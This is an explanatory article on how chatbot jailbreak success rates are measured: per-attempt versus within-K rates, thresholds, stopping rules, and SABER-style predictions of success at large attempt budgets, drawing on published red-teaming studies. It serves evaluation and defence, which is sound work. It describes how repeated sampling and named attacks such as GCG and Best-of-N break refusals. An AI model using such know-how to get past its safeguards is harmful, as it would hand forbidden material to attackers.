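# Measuring how often a chatbot is jailbroken: attempt budgets, success thresholds and resetting between trials

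## What a jailbreak rate counts

A jailbreak is an input that gets a chatbot to produce what its developer's rules forbid, such as instructions for a crime. Developers train chatbots to refuse, and the training usually works. AI companies, academic researchers and government institutes try to jailbreak chatbots to learn how often it fails, and publish the result as a percentage called the attack success rate (ASR).

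Two testers can put the same questions to the same chatbot and report jailbreak rates of 10% and 60% without either making a mistake, because they can define the rate differently. The rate can be the share of attempts that worked, the share of forbidden things that the chatbot produced at least once, or the share that it produced every time.

### Requests, attempts and judges

A tester begins with a test set, a list of forbidden requests. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) has 100 requests, covering ten kinds of misuse that OpenAI's usage policies prohibit. One request is for a phishing email, a message that tricks people into handing over their passwords.

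An attempt is one try at getting a request answered. The tester may state the request plainly or disguise it, and may reword it between tries, so ten rewordings of the phishing request make ten attempts at one request. An attempt can also span several messages. A user's message and the chatbot's reply make a turn, and a conversation is a series of turns in which each reply depends on the earlier turns as well as the latest message. If a tester fails for nine turns and gets the forbidden answer on the tenth, that is one success in one attempt if the attempt is the conversation, and one in ten if the attempt is the message. A study therefore has to state which unit it uses for readers to interpret its percentage.

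A judge must then decide whether a reply counts as a jailbreak. The judge can be a person, a filter that looks for phrases of refusal, or another AI model with written instructions. Chao and colleagues found all three in use, with no standard definition of a valid jailbreak. Judges make errors, and these matter more as the number of replies grows, but the arithmetic is easier to follow if we first assume every verdict is correct.

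The name "attack success rate" suggests a share of attempts. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, call it misleading because jailbreak studies compute the share of requests on which the attacker got what they wanted, and each study chooses how many tries to allow per request. Yet their own introduction defines the rate as the share of attacks that succeeded, which suggests the two are easily confused. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ask testers to state whether they count replies or requests.

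### Why the same message gets different replies

The distinction would hardly matter if a chatbot always gave the same reply to the same message. It does not. A chatbot composes its reply one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step the language model behind the chatbot gives every possible next token a score, and the software turns the scores into probabilities and draws a token at random. A setting called temperature, T, controls how random the draw is. The software divides each score by T before the conversion:

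$$P(\text{token } i) = \frac{e^{s_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/T}}$$

where $s_i$ is the score of token i. Take a simplified case with only two possible openings, "Sorry" with a score of 5 and "Sure" with a score of 2. At T = 1, "Sure" has a probability of 4.7%, or about one reply in 21. At T = 0.5 it falls to about one in 400. At T = 0 the software skips the draw and takes the token with the highest score, so "Sure" never comes up. Since every later token depends on the ones before it, a reply that happens to open with "Sure" may go on to supply something that the chatbot refuses the other 20 times.

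A low temperature reduces variation but doesn't eliminate it. *The temperature parameter* (2026), a University of New Mexico teaching page, shows a model at temperature 0.2 suggesting an unusual name for a cat three times. All three suggestions are forms of "Sir Whiskerflame", worded differently each time.

Because replies vary, a chatbot may refuse a forbidden request on one try and help on another. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, put 876 harmful requests to four small open models, five times at each of four temperatures between 0 and 1. An AI judge labelled each reply as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests drew more than one label over the 20 replies. These figures include requests that drew only refusals and partial answers, so they overstate how often a model switched from refusal to full compliance. Labels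 also varied more where the rules are debatable. On Llama 3.1 8B, fewer than 16 of the 20 replies shared a label for 89% of the requests for copyrighted material, but for none of the 15 requests about self-harm.

Sending the same request many times turns up harmful answers that a single try misses. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 requests to Llama 2 7B in their original wording, at temperature 0.8. With one reply per request, their AI judge found no successes. With 100 replies per request, it found at least one success on 25 of the 50, though the researchers' informal reading put the share at about 42%. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports a test with 10,000 replies to each of 313 requests at temperature 1.0. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share of requests with a harmful answer rose from 1.6%, with a single reply at temperature 0, to 74.0%. These models are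 small, so their percentages are weak evidence about the largest commercial chatbots, although those chatbots also use random sampling.

Even with the temperature set to 0, 5% to 12% of requests in Larsen's test drew mixed labels. Inconsistent judging explains some of these, and for one model it alone accounts for at least 9 of the 81 requests with mixed labels. Another cause is rounding, which *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical essay from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces step by step. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions affects the total. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, whereas subtracting 10²⁰ from itself before adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server processes many users' messages together in a batch, and the size of the batch, which depends on how busy the server is, affects the order of the additions. When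 two tokens have almost equal scores, a rounding difference can change which one scores higher, and the rest of the reply can then differ. The developer Anthropic warns programmers in its reference pages that even at a temperature of 0.0, results "will not be fully deterministic".

Several recent chatbots no longer let testers change the temperature. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 reject any temperature but the default, which the reference pages give as 1.0. A user's post in *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes an error message with the same restriction for GPT-5 mini. Because testers cannot turn off the randomness in these models, they can only measure it by repeating attempts enough times.

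### One log, five rates

In the following invented log, a tester makes five attempts at each of ten requests. Each attempt is a single message in a new conversation, and a tick marks each reply that the judge counts as a jailbreak.

| Request | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Attempt 3 | Attempt 4 | Attempt 5 | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 5 |
| B | ✓ | – | ✓ | ✓ | – | 3 |
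| C | – | – | – | ✓ | – | 1 |
| D | ✓ | – | – | – | – | 1 |
| E | – | ✓ | – | – | – | 1 |
| F | – | – | – | – | ✓ | 1 |
| G | – | – | – | – | – | 0 |
| H | – | – | – | – | – | 0 |
| I | – | – | – | – | – | 0 |
| J | – | – | – | – | – | 0 |

Five different rates follow from it, all of them correct.

| What the tester counts | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts, out of all attempts | (5 + 3 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1) ÷ (10 × 5) = 12 ÷ 50 | 24% |
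| Successful first attempts, out of all first attempts | A, B and D: 3 ÷ 10 | 30% |
| Requests with at least one success in five | A to F: 6 ÷ 10 | 60% |
| Requests with at least three successes in five | A and B: 2 ÷ 10 | 20% |
| Requests with five successes in five | A: 1 ÷ 10 | 10% |

The 24% and 30% figures differ because of luck. Both estimate the per-attempt rate, the chance that a single attempt at a request from this set succeeds, but the 24% comes from fifty attempts and the 30% from only ten. If the tester had counted only the second attempts, the result would have been 20%.

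The 60%, the 20% and the 10% measure different things, so more data would not make them converge. The 60% is the relevant figure for an attacker who needs the forbidden answer only once and can ask five times. It is usually called success within K, or ASR@K, where K is the attempt budget, the largest number of attempts the tester allows on each request. For a single request with a fixed chance p of success per attempt, it equals 1 − (1 − p)^K, so it rises as K grows. The 20% and the 10% measure how reliably the chatbot produces forbidden material, and are more useful to someone less concerned about a single slip.

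A reader can't calculate success within K attempts from the per-attempt rate alone. Suppose ten requests are each tried five times and 12 of the 50 attempts succeed, a per-attempt rate of 24%. If the successes all fall on three requests, as 5, 5 and 2, success within five attempts is 30%. If they include at least one for every request, it is 100%. Chouldechova and colleagues found a similar effect when they put 100 requests to versions of Llama 2 under 49 sampling settings, taking 49 replies per request at each. The per-attempt rate stayed near 20% at all but the highest temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one success rose with temperature because the successes were spread over more requests. Many requests became less likely to succeed on a given try, while others that had almost never succeeded began to do so occasionally.

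All five calculations are possible only because the tester kept going after a success. Many testers stop at the first success to save money. Under that rule, the tester would stop after one attempt on A, B and D, two on E, four on C and five on F, and would use all five attempts on each of the four requests that never succeed. That makes 34 attempts and 6 successes. The share of requests that succeed within five attempts is still 60%, but successes divided by attempts falls from 24% to 18%, and nobody can tell which requests would have succeeded three times.

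Published comparisons mix these figures. Chouldechova and colleagues criticize a 2023 study that reported 89% for its own attack and 31% for a rival one on the same Llama 2 chatbot. Its researchers took one reply per request for the rival attack. For their own, they generated 392 replies per request and used an automatic scorer to pick the most promising one for the judge. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to a drug trial that compares two-year survival on the new treatment with three-year survival on the old. The new attack may still be better, but these two percentages are not enough to establish that.

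### From a reply to a verdict on a model

A jailbreak rate can be a percentage of attempts, requests or models. In the log, 24% is a rate of attempts, and 60%, 20% and 10% are rates of requests. The log covers only one chatbot, which either passes or fails, so calculating a percentage of models requires testing several. If six out of eight fail, the failure rate is 75%, but this doesn't measure the chance that a given attempt on any one of them will work.

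Moving from one level to the next requires a threshold, and there are three different thresholds. A quality threshold determines whether a reply gets a tick or a dash. Nguyen and colleagues applied one using the scoring rules of StrongREJECT, a published scheme for grading replies to forbidden requests. The judge rates how specific and how convincing a reply is, each from 1 to 5. The score is calculated by adding the two ratings, subtracting 2 and dividing the result by 8. A refusal scores 0. They counted a reply as a success if it scored above 0.5, so ratings of 3 and 3 (0.5) fall short, while 3 and 4 (0.625) pass. If the one success on request C had scored 0.625, raising the threshold to 0.7 would change its tick to a dash. The per-attempt rate would fall to 11 ÷ 50, or 22%, and success within five attempts to 50%, but the share of requests with at least three successes would stay at 20%.

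The success threshold is the number of attempts that must succeed for a request to count as compromised. It is written "m of n", meaning at least m successes in n attempts. Thresholds of one of five, three of five and five of five gave the 60%, 20% and 10% rates. Testers may require more than one success, partly to avoid counting flukes and judge errors, but a higher m also misses rare successes that a patient attacker would find.

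A third threshold, on the number of compromised requests, determines whether the chatbot as a whole passes or fails. Suppose it fails if at least two of its ten requests are compromised. If one successful attempt out of five is enough to compromise a request, six requests are compromised and the chatbot fails. If three are needed, exactly two requests are compromised and it still fails. If all five are needed, only request A is compromised, and the chatbot passes on the same fifty replies.

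A "50% threshold" could mean a score above 0.5 on one reply, success on half the attempts at one request, or success on half the requests in the test set. To interpret a published figure, a reader needs to know which of these the tester set at 50% and what values the other two had.

Before sending the first message, a tester makes several decisions that depend on the target quantity, the true rate that the test should estimate (statisticians call it the estimand). This might be how often an attacker with 100 tries succeeds. The tester first sets the attempt budget and decides whether to run a large budget in full or predict its result from a smaller test. Next, the tester decides whether to reset the conversation between attempts, so that nothing carries over, or make each attempt in the same conversation. The tester then chooses the judge, the success threshold, and the number of requests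 and attempts needed for a reliable figure.

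## Choosing how many attempts each request gets

The attempt budget should match the number of attempts that the kind of user being studied would make. A curious user who gives up at the first refusal makes one attempt, so the per-attempt success rate is the right measure for them. A determined attacker can use a program to send the same request thousands of times until it gets a useful answer. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, argue that tests with only a few attempts underestimate the risk from such attackers, and that the chance of at least one success within a large number of attempts, K, is a better measure of it.

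A developer can also use the per-attempt rate to estimate how many harmful answers its chatbot gives in total. If users make 10,000 attempts a day and 1% succeed, the chatbot gives about 100 harmful answers a day, whether the attempts come from one person or from 10,000.

### What makes two rates comparable

In security, a threat model describes an attacker's aims and means. Chouldechova and colleagues propose a three-part threat model for jailbreaks: a definition of success, the range of requests the test set represents, and the conditions the attacker works under, such as their resources and access to the model. The tester must also decide how to combine several attempts into one result per request. Together, these choices determine the quantity the test is meant to estimate.

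They consider a comparison of two jailbreak rates sound if it meets two conditions. The quantities the rates are meant to measure must be worth comparing (conceptual coherence), and each rate must measure its own quantity accurately (measurement validity). Comparing success in one attempt with success within 100 attempts fails the first condition.

Coherence can fail even when the number of tries is the same. Suppose one jailbreak template works only on the first 50 requests in a 100-request test set, and another works only on the remaining 50. Counting a request as jailbroken if either template works gives a success rate of 100%, while taking the rate of the best single template gives 50%. Chouldechova and colleagues found that both calculations have been called "Top-1".

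A jailbreak success rate can be an invalid measure of safety even when the attempt budgets match. In 2024 Junjie Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreak attacks and reported success rates above 80% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for requests about political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests in that category against the OpenAI policy that probably applied at the time. Answering one of them would clearly have broken the policy, answering two clearly would not have, and the other seven were borderline. Several only asked whether the chatbot could do something, so a harmless "yes" might count as a jailbreak. The 80% figure is therefore poor evidence that the models were unsafe.

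### From one attempt to many

Suppose a request has a fixed chance p of success on each attempt, and no attempt affects the next. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, two attempts both fail with probability (1 − p)², and K attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^K. In every other case at least one succeeds, which gives the formula for success within K:

$$\text{success within } K = 1 - (1-p)^K$$

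A small p grows quickly. Promptfoo's *Why Attack Success Rate (ASR) Isn't Comparable Across Jailbreak Papers*, a blog post from a maker of AI testing software, works through the case of p = 1%. Success within K is 9.6% for 10 attempts, 39.5% for 50 and 98% for 392. Solving the formula for K shows how many attempts an attacker needs to reach a chance q of success:

$$K = \frac{\ln(1-q)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

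At p = 1%, an attacker needs 69 attempts for an even chance of at least one success, and 299 for a 95% chance. If the developer cuts p to 0.1%, an even chance takes 693 attempts, which is still easy for someone who can automate them and has no message limit.

The formula applies to a single request. If p varies across the requests in a test set, the average p determines only a range of possible results. The table shows four invented test sets of 100 requests, each with an average per-attempt success rate of 5%.

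| Chance of success per attempt | Success within 10 | Success within 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% for all 100 requests | 40% | 99% |
| 10% for 50 requests, 0% for the rest | 33% | 50% |
| 50% for 10 requests, 0% for the rest | 10% | 10% |
| 100% for 5 requests, 0% for the rest | 5% | 5% |

With ten attempts, the result can lie anywhere from 5% to 40%. It is lowest when the successes all fall on a few requests, because repeating an attempt that always works gains nothing, and neither does repeating one that never works. It is highest when every request has the same small chance, because every extra attempt then has some chance of breaking a request that has held so far. For an average $\bar p$, the limits are

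$$\bar p \;\le\; \text{ASR@}K \;\le\; 1-(1-\bar p)^K$$

The lower limit holds because K attempts at a request are at least as likely to produce a success as one attempt. The upper limit holds because the curve of 1 − (1 − p)^K against p flattens as p rises. If the p values of two requests move further apart by equal amounts, the average p stays the same, but the chance of success within K attempts falls more for the harder request than it rises for the easier one.

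If one company reports that 5% of attempts on its chatbot succeed, and another reports that 30% of requests succeed within ten attempts, the two chatbots could be identical. Two chatbots with the same per-attempt rate of 5% can also differ eightfold in the share of requests that succeed within ten attempts.

Converting a published figure back into a per-attempt rate has the same problem. Promptfoo offers the approximation p ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR)^(1/K), but warns that it assumes independent attempts with equal chances. For a success rate of 40% within ten attempts, it gives 5%, the lowest average per-attempt rate consistent with that figure. If the same 40% of requests succeed on every attempt, the per-attempt rate is 40%.

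In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran an attack on the model Gemma 2 9B 100 times for each of 100 requests, under each of two defenses. SAGE stopped 99.8% of the attempts and a filter called Llama Guard 3 stopped 95.6%, so the filter let through about 22 times as many. Yet the attacker got at least one harmful answer on 12 requests with SAGE and on 10 with the filter, because the filter's failures were concentrated on a few requests. The gap between 12 and 10 is too small to rank the defenses, but a reader who saw only the per-attempt rates would have thought SAGE was far safer.

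Rankings can also reverse as the budget grows. When Feng and colleagues attacked GPT-4.1 mini with requests from HarmBench, a public test set, the attack ADV-LLM did better than the attack Augmentation with a single attempt, but by 15 attempts Augmentation was ahead. Models can change places too. In *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) found that Gemma 3 1B was safer than Llama 3.1 8B against someone who tries once, but less safe against someone who tries 50 times. They used an attack called GCG on 100 HarmBench requests. With one reply per request, it succeeded on 20% for Gemma and 37% for Llama; with 50 replies, those rates rose to 87% and 79%.

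### Estimating success within K from a log

A tester who has stored the result of every attempt can calculate success within any smaller budget without running the test again. Suppose a request has c successes in M stored attempts, and the question is how often an attacker with N tries would succeed. Imagine picking N of the M attempts at random. There are C(M, N) ways to pick them, where C(M, N) is the number of different groups of N that M items can form. Of these groups, C(M − c, N) contain only failures. The estimated chance of at least one success is therefore

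$$1 - \frac{\binom{M-c}{N}}{\binom{M}{N}}$$

and the average of this over all requests is the estimate of ASR@N. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) describes the same calculation for AI agents as a random choice of some of the stored attempts at each task, followed by a count of the tasks with at least one success.

For one success in ten attempts and a budget of five, C(9, 5) is 126 and C(10, 5) is 252, so the estimate is 1 − 126/252, or 50%. This is because a random half of the attempts has an even chance of including the successful one. A tester might instead take p as 1 ÷ 10 and use the earlier formula, which gives 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%.

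The second method, plugging in the observed rate, gives answers that are too low on average. Suppose the request's true chance is 10% per attempt, so the correct answer is 41%. About 35% of ten-attempt logs will contain no successes, 39% will contain one, and the rest will contain two or more. Over many logs, the counting method averages 41%, while the plug-in method averages 35%. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) gave the counting formula in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, for a test of how often an AI model writes working programs, and showed that the plug-in method is biased.

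Applied to the invented log of ten requests with five attempts each, the estimator gives a whole curve:

| Attempt budget | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success within budget | 24% | 35% | 44% | 52% | 60% |

Plugging the overall per-attempt rate of 24% into the formula for a single request would have given a success rate of 75% for five attempts instead of 60%, because it treats all ten requests as equally hard. The tester must apply the estimator to each request separately and then average the results. The estimator also can't be used for more attempts than were stored, so predicting success within 10,000 attempts from 100 stored attempts per request requires further assumptions about the hardest requests.

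A curve of success rate against attempt budget is more useful than a single point, since readers can look up the budget that matches the attacker they worry about. It also leaves testers less room to choose a flattering figure. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in AI safety testing, recommends that testers choose their budgets before the test and report results for several of them.

Success within K also assumes that the attacker can tell which of the K replies is good enough, because it counts a request as broken if any one of them is. Chen and colleagues measured how much this can matter for programs, where automatic tests show whether the code works. One of their models solved 37.7% of problems with a single try. With 100 tries it solved 77.5% if the tests picked out the working program, but only 44.5% if the researchers submitted the program to which the model gave the highest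 average probability. An attacker can see at once whether a poem is insulting, but may be unable to tell correct instructions for making a dangerous chemical from plausible wrong ones. In the second case, success within K overstates what the attacker gains from repeated tries.

### Comparing an attack with plain repetition

Researchers who invent a jailbreak usually want to show that it works better than existing ones or than no jailbreak at all. Giving it more attempts can be enough to make it look better. Chouldechova and colleagues criticize a comparison in which one attack had a success rate of 89% and another, GCG, had 31%. The first attack had 392 tries at each request, while GCG had one. Since a 1% chance per try is enough for 98% success in 392 tries, an attack far weaker than GCG could have produced the higher rate. GCG creates a new version of its prompt at each of 500 steps, and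 Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer comparison would have let it use 392 of those versions.

Chouldechova and colleagues also tested how much repetition achieves without an attack. They sent the 160 unmodified requests 50 times each to Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, at a temperature of 2.0, and got at least one success on 83% of the requests. Chu and colleagues had sent these requests only once as a baseline, but had allowed each of their 17 attacks about 50 tries per request. Their best attack had reached 88% on this model, and many of the others had stayed below 60%.

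The 83% is not directly comparable with those figures because the two teams used different judges. It also comes from an easy test set, since Llama 2 7B had answered 31% of the unmodified requests on the first try in the original study. The result is good evidence that the one-try baseline understated how well repetition works, but weaker evidence about requests that a chatbot firmly refuses.

In tests on a somewhat newer model, repetition accounted for less of the attacks' success. Beyer and colleagues sent unmodified HarmBench requests to Llama 3.1 8B and succeeded on 46% of them within 50 tries and 65% within 1,000. Raising the temperature above about 1.0 made the attacks less successful because the replies became incoherent. The most successful version of GCG in their tests reached 84% within 50 tries. Zhang and colleagues allowed up to 100 tries at each of 100 requests on the same model.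 Plain repetition succeeded on 52 requests, while four ways of altering the prompts succeeded on 69, 89, 95 and 99.

These attacks do beat repetition, but the second attack's 89% success rate overstates its effect. Repeating the unmodified requests with the same budget gave 52%, so the alterations added 37 percentage points. Nguyen and colleagues recommend testing the unmodified requests twice, once with a single try and once with as many tries as the attack gets. They also ask researchers to keep the result for every request, which shows whether the attack works on requests that repetition would not have broken or mostly on those it would have.

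Many attacks revise a prompt over and over, and some of them owe much of their success to the extra tries. A rising success rate therefore doesn't prove that the revisions help. Beyer and colleagues tested this for five attacks by taking 50 replies to the prompt from each step and comparing the results with those of the first prompt. Only GCG and, to a lesser extent, PAIR consistently improved their prompts. AutoDAN did not, partly because its hand-written starting prompts already worked well on two of the models.

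Attacks given the same number of tries may still use different amounts of computing. Beyer and colleagues estimate that one step of revising a prompt takes between 35 and 392 times as much computing as generating one more reply, depending on the attack. At their figure of 92 for GCG, 250 steps followed by a single reply use as much computing as about 23,000 replies, but would be recorded as one try if only replies were counted. Beyer and colleagues therefore compare attacks using equal amounts of computing, which suits an attacker who runs the model on their own machines. Someone using a commercial chatbot may be limited more by how many messages they can send before the developer suspends their account, in which case a budget in messages is better.

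### Stopping at the first success

Stopping work on a request once an attempt succeeds doesn't change success within K. The tester can still recover the whole curve by recording which attempt first succeeded on each request. For the invented log, the curve is 30%, 40%, 40%, 50%, 60%. It is bumpier than the curve from the complete log because it uses less data.

The per-attempt rate is harder to recover. Suppose every request has a 10% chance per attempt, and the tester keeps trying each one until it succeeds. A tempting method is to give each request a rate of 1 divided by the number of attempts it took, and to average these rates. A tenth of the requests succeed at once and get a rate of 1, which by itself brings the average to 0.1. Another 9% succeed on the second attempt and get a rate of 0.5, which adds 0.045. With all the later successes included, the average is

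$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\ln\frac{1}{p} = \frac{0.1}{0.9}\times 2.303 \approx 0.26$$

so the method reports 26% when the true rate is 10%.

Dividing all successes by all attempts avoids this error if every request is equally hard. When requests differ, it gives too low a rate, as it did for the invented log. Suppose half the requests succeed on 50% of attempts, the other half never succeed, and the tester allows up to ten attempts. The true per-attempt rate is 25%. But the tester stops after about two attempts on each of the easy requests and makes all ten on each of the others, so the log has about one success for every 12 attempts, or 8%.

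A tester who needs the per-attempt rate should run the full budget of attempts on every request. If that takes too many attempts, running the full budget on a random sample of requests gives an unbiased but less precise estimate. In either case, readers need to know the stopping rule.

It also helps to report the number of attempts needed for the first success, since two attacks with similar success rates within K attempts can differ widely on this measure. Promptfoo suggests giving the median and the 95th percentile. If a complete log contains M attempts in random order and c successes, the expected position of the first success is (M + 1) ÷ (c + 1), so one success in ten attempts gives 5.5. Zhang and colleagues used this formula to compare two attacks on undefended models. Within 100 attempts, the attacks succeeded on 95 and 89 of 100 requests on Llama 3.1 8B, and on 96 and 92 on Qwen 2.5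 7B. But the median number of attempts was below two for one attack and above 11 for the other. These medians exclude requests that never succeeded, so they make sense only alongside the success rate.

### Attempts that are copies of each other

A hundred attempts are more informative than one only if their results can differ. Zhang and colleagues discovered that some of theirs could not, because one of their attacks always turned a given request into the same prompt, and they had set the model's temperature to 0 with a fixed random seed. Apart from small variations in how the server processed its batches, all 100 attempts at a request were the same. Reading the replies would not have exposed the mistake, because each was a genuine reply from the model. They raised the temperature to 1.0 and reran the entire experiment.

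As a check, they now recommend dividing the number of distinct replies to each request by the number of attempts, then taking the median over all requests. A hundred identical replies to a request give 0.01. In the main tests of the repeated experiment, the median was between 0.97 and 1.00. A low median is worth investigating but does not prove a mistake, since a filter that blocks every attempt may return the same refusal each time.

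Partial copies cause a milder version of the problem. *UpSkill* (2026), a paper on making AI models' answers more varied, gives a rough rule for the number of independent attempts that k related ones are worth:

$$k_{\text{eff}} \approx \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

Here ρ is the correlation between the results of any two attempts. A hundred attempts are worth a hundred independent ones if ρ is 0, about nine if it is 0.1, and one if it is 1. The paper calls the rule crude, but it shows that even a weak correlation makes a large budget worth far fewer independent attempts. Attempts in the same conversation may also be connected because the chatbot can see the earlier ones.

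Some filters that check messages before they reach the chatbot always give the same verdict on the same message. A tester who sends one wording of each request 100 times through such a filter will report a budget of 100 but give the filter only one chance to fail on each request, however much the chatbot's replies would vary. Llama Guard 3 worked this way when Zhang and colleagues used it to screen users' messages to Llama 3.1 8B. With one type of attack, they broke 13 of 100 requests when they repeated a single wording of each request 100 times, and 57 when they changed the wording between tries.

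## Predicting success at large attempt budgets from a small test

A test with 10,000 attempts at each of 159 requests produces 1.59 million replies, and a judge has to assess every one. The tester must repeat the work for each attack and each new version of the chatbot. An attacker who wants a single answer needs at most 10,000 replies and can stop at the first success. Many testers can't make 10,000 attempts at every request, so they make perhaps 100 at each and predict what a larger test would find.

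Most of these predictions build on a pattern that Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) found in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*. They made up to 10,000 attempts at each of 159 HarmBench requests, randomly altering the text each time, and succeeded at least once on 89% of the requests with GPT-4o and 78% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They estimated that a run of 100 attempts cost about $9 on GPT-4o and $34 on Gemini 1.5 Pro, and a run of 10,000 about $870 and $3,400.

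The pattern is a power law, in which a quantity shrinks by the same proportion each time the number of attempts grows tenfold:

$$-\ln(\text{ASR@}N) \approx a N^{-b}$$

On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, jailbreaking succeeded on 41% of requests within 100 attempts, 63% within 1,000 and 78% within 10,000. The negative logarithms of these rates are 0.89, 0.47 and 0.25, so each tenfold increase in attempts roughly halved the negative logarithm. If that continued, 100,000 attempts would succeed on about 88% of requests.

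Hughes and colleagues checked the method by fitting the curve to the first 1,000 attempts and predicting success within 10,000. The average error for text was 4.4 percentage points. The predictions were consistently too low for models that ended with high success rates, partly because the calculation assumed that any request that had not yet succeeded never would.

Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) explain in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* why fitting a straight line to such a curve on logarithmic scales is unreliable. The points all come from the same attempts, so they are not independent, and some are more precise than others. The power law may also hold only at large budgets, in which case a line fitted to the first 100 attempts has the wrong slope. The researchers instead estimate how success rates vary between requests and calculate the curve from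 that estimate.

### How SABER works

Feng and colleagues take the same approach in their method, SABER. The tester makes n attempts at each request, counts the successes, k, and then finds a distribution of success rates that could have produced those counts. SABER uses the Beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1 and has two parameters, α and β. Its average is α/(α + β). If α is below 1, rates cluster near 0, and if β is below 1, they cluster near 1.

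The tester knows only each request's count, not its true rate. Three successes in 100 attempts could easily come from a rate of 2% or 5%. The Beta-binomial formula allows for this by averaging over all possible rates, which gives the probability of seeing k successes in n attempts:

$$P(k) = \binom{n}{k}\frac{B(k+\alpha,\; n-k+\beta)}{B(\alpha,\beta)}, \qquad B(a,b)=\frac{\Gamma(a)\,\Gamma(b)}{\Gamma(a+b)}$$

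The gamma function, Γ, extends factorials to fractions, and for a positive whole number x it equals (x − 1)!. A computer searches for the α and β that maximize the product of the probabilities for all the requests. Fitting a Beta curve directly to the observed rates, k/n, would be simpler, but it would treat a request with no successes in ten attempts as having a success rate of exactly zero.

The last step is the prediction. A request with rate p withstands N attempts with probability (1 − p)^N, and averaging this over the Beta distribution gives the unbroken share, the proportion of requests on which all N attempts fail. For large N, the result is approximately

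$$\text{ASR@}N \approx 1-\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha}$$

Suppose α is 0.4 and β is 4. The average per-attempt rate is 0.4 ÷ 4.4, or 9%. The fraction in the formula is Γ(4.4)/Γ(4), or 1.69, and 100^(−0.4) is 0.158, so 27% of requests remain unbroken after 100 attempts. The success rate is therefore 73% within 100 attempts, 89% within 1,000 and 96% within 10,000. If every request had the same 9% rate, success would exceed 99.9% within 100 attempts. The approximation is poor for small budgets. At ten attempts it gives 33%, while the exact average is 41%.

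A second version of SABER starts from the success rate that the tester measured within n attempts and uses only α from the fit:

$$\text{ASR@}N \approx 1-(1-\text{ASR@}n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

If the measured rate within 100 attempts were 70% rather than 73%, this anchored version would predict 88% within 1,000. Feng and colleagues found it the more accurate of the two in most of their tests.

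The parameter α describes how quickly repeated attempts break the hardest requests. Each tenfold increase in attempts multiplies the share of requests still unbroken by 10^(−α), so 40% of them remain unbroken when α is 0.4 and 71% when α is 0.15. A small α therefore means that many requests have success rates very close to zero and that extra attempts break them slowly. Feng and colleagues state the opposite in one passage, but their formula implies this reading.

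The formula can also give the number of attempts needed to reach a chosen success rate. In the example, 90% takes about 1,200 attempts and 95% takes about 6,600. Halving the share of unbroken requests from 10% to 5% takes more than five times as many attempts because only the hardest requests are left.

Differences in α also explain why the Augmentation attack overtook ADV-LLM on GPT-4.1 mini as the attempt budget grew. Under one of the judges, the fitted distribution for ADV-LLM has an average per-attempt success rate of 27% and an α of 0.16, compared with 15% and 0.37 for Augmentation. ADV-LLM often works on some requests and almost never on others, so repeating it helps less. Within 1,000 attempts, ADV-LLM succeeded on 75% of requests and Augmentation on 93%.

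### How accurate the predictions are

Feng and colleagues tested SABER on all twelve combinations of three attacks, two models (GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3.1 8B) and two AI judges. For each combination, they made 10,000 attempts at each of 159 HarmBench requests. To simulate a small test, they then randomly drew 100 of the stored attempts per request and used them to predict success within 1,000 attempts.

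The anchored version's predictions were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for the plug-in method, which puts each request's observed rate into the formula for success within K attempts. The paper's introduction gives SABER's error as 1.25 points, but the abstract gives 1.66, which matches the average of the twelve published errors.

The average somewhat overstates SABER's accuracy because the true success rate was above 97% in six of the twelve combinations, where a prediction that rose steeply could hardly miss by much. In the other six, SABER's average error was 2.5 points, still far below the plug-in method's 17. Its worst prediction was 82.5% where the true rate was 88.6%. Nine of the twelve predictions were too low, the more dangerous error because it makes a chatbot look safer than it is.

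In these tests, Feng and colleagues predicted only ten times beyond the measured budget and did not test the most expensive models, such as GPT-5.2. They also drew the small test and the true result from the same pool of attempts in random order, so the comparison can't show what happens when later attempts differ from earlier ones, for example because the developer has updated a filter.

*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) tested predictions at 100 times the measured budget. Biroli made 10,000 attempts at each of 400 requests on two small open models, Qwen2.5 3B and 7B, and compared the results with predictions from a separate run of 100 altered versions of each request. The Beta distribution's estimates of the share of requests left unbroken were off by an average factor of about 1.3 to 1.9, depending on the model and the judge. At a factor of 1.9, a tester might predict that 19% of requests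 would remain unbroken when the true share was 10%.

Biroli attributes the error to the assumption that α stays fixed. On the 7B model, the exponent measured from the curve rose from 0.33 at around 30 attempts to 0.89 at around 3,000. The hardest requests succeeded in fewer attempts than a single power law would predict, which may also explain why most of Feng and colleagues' predictions were too low.

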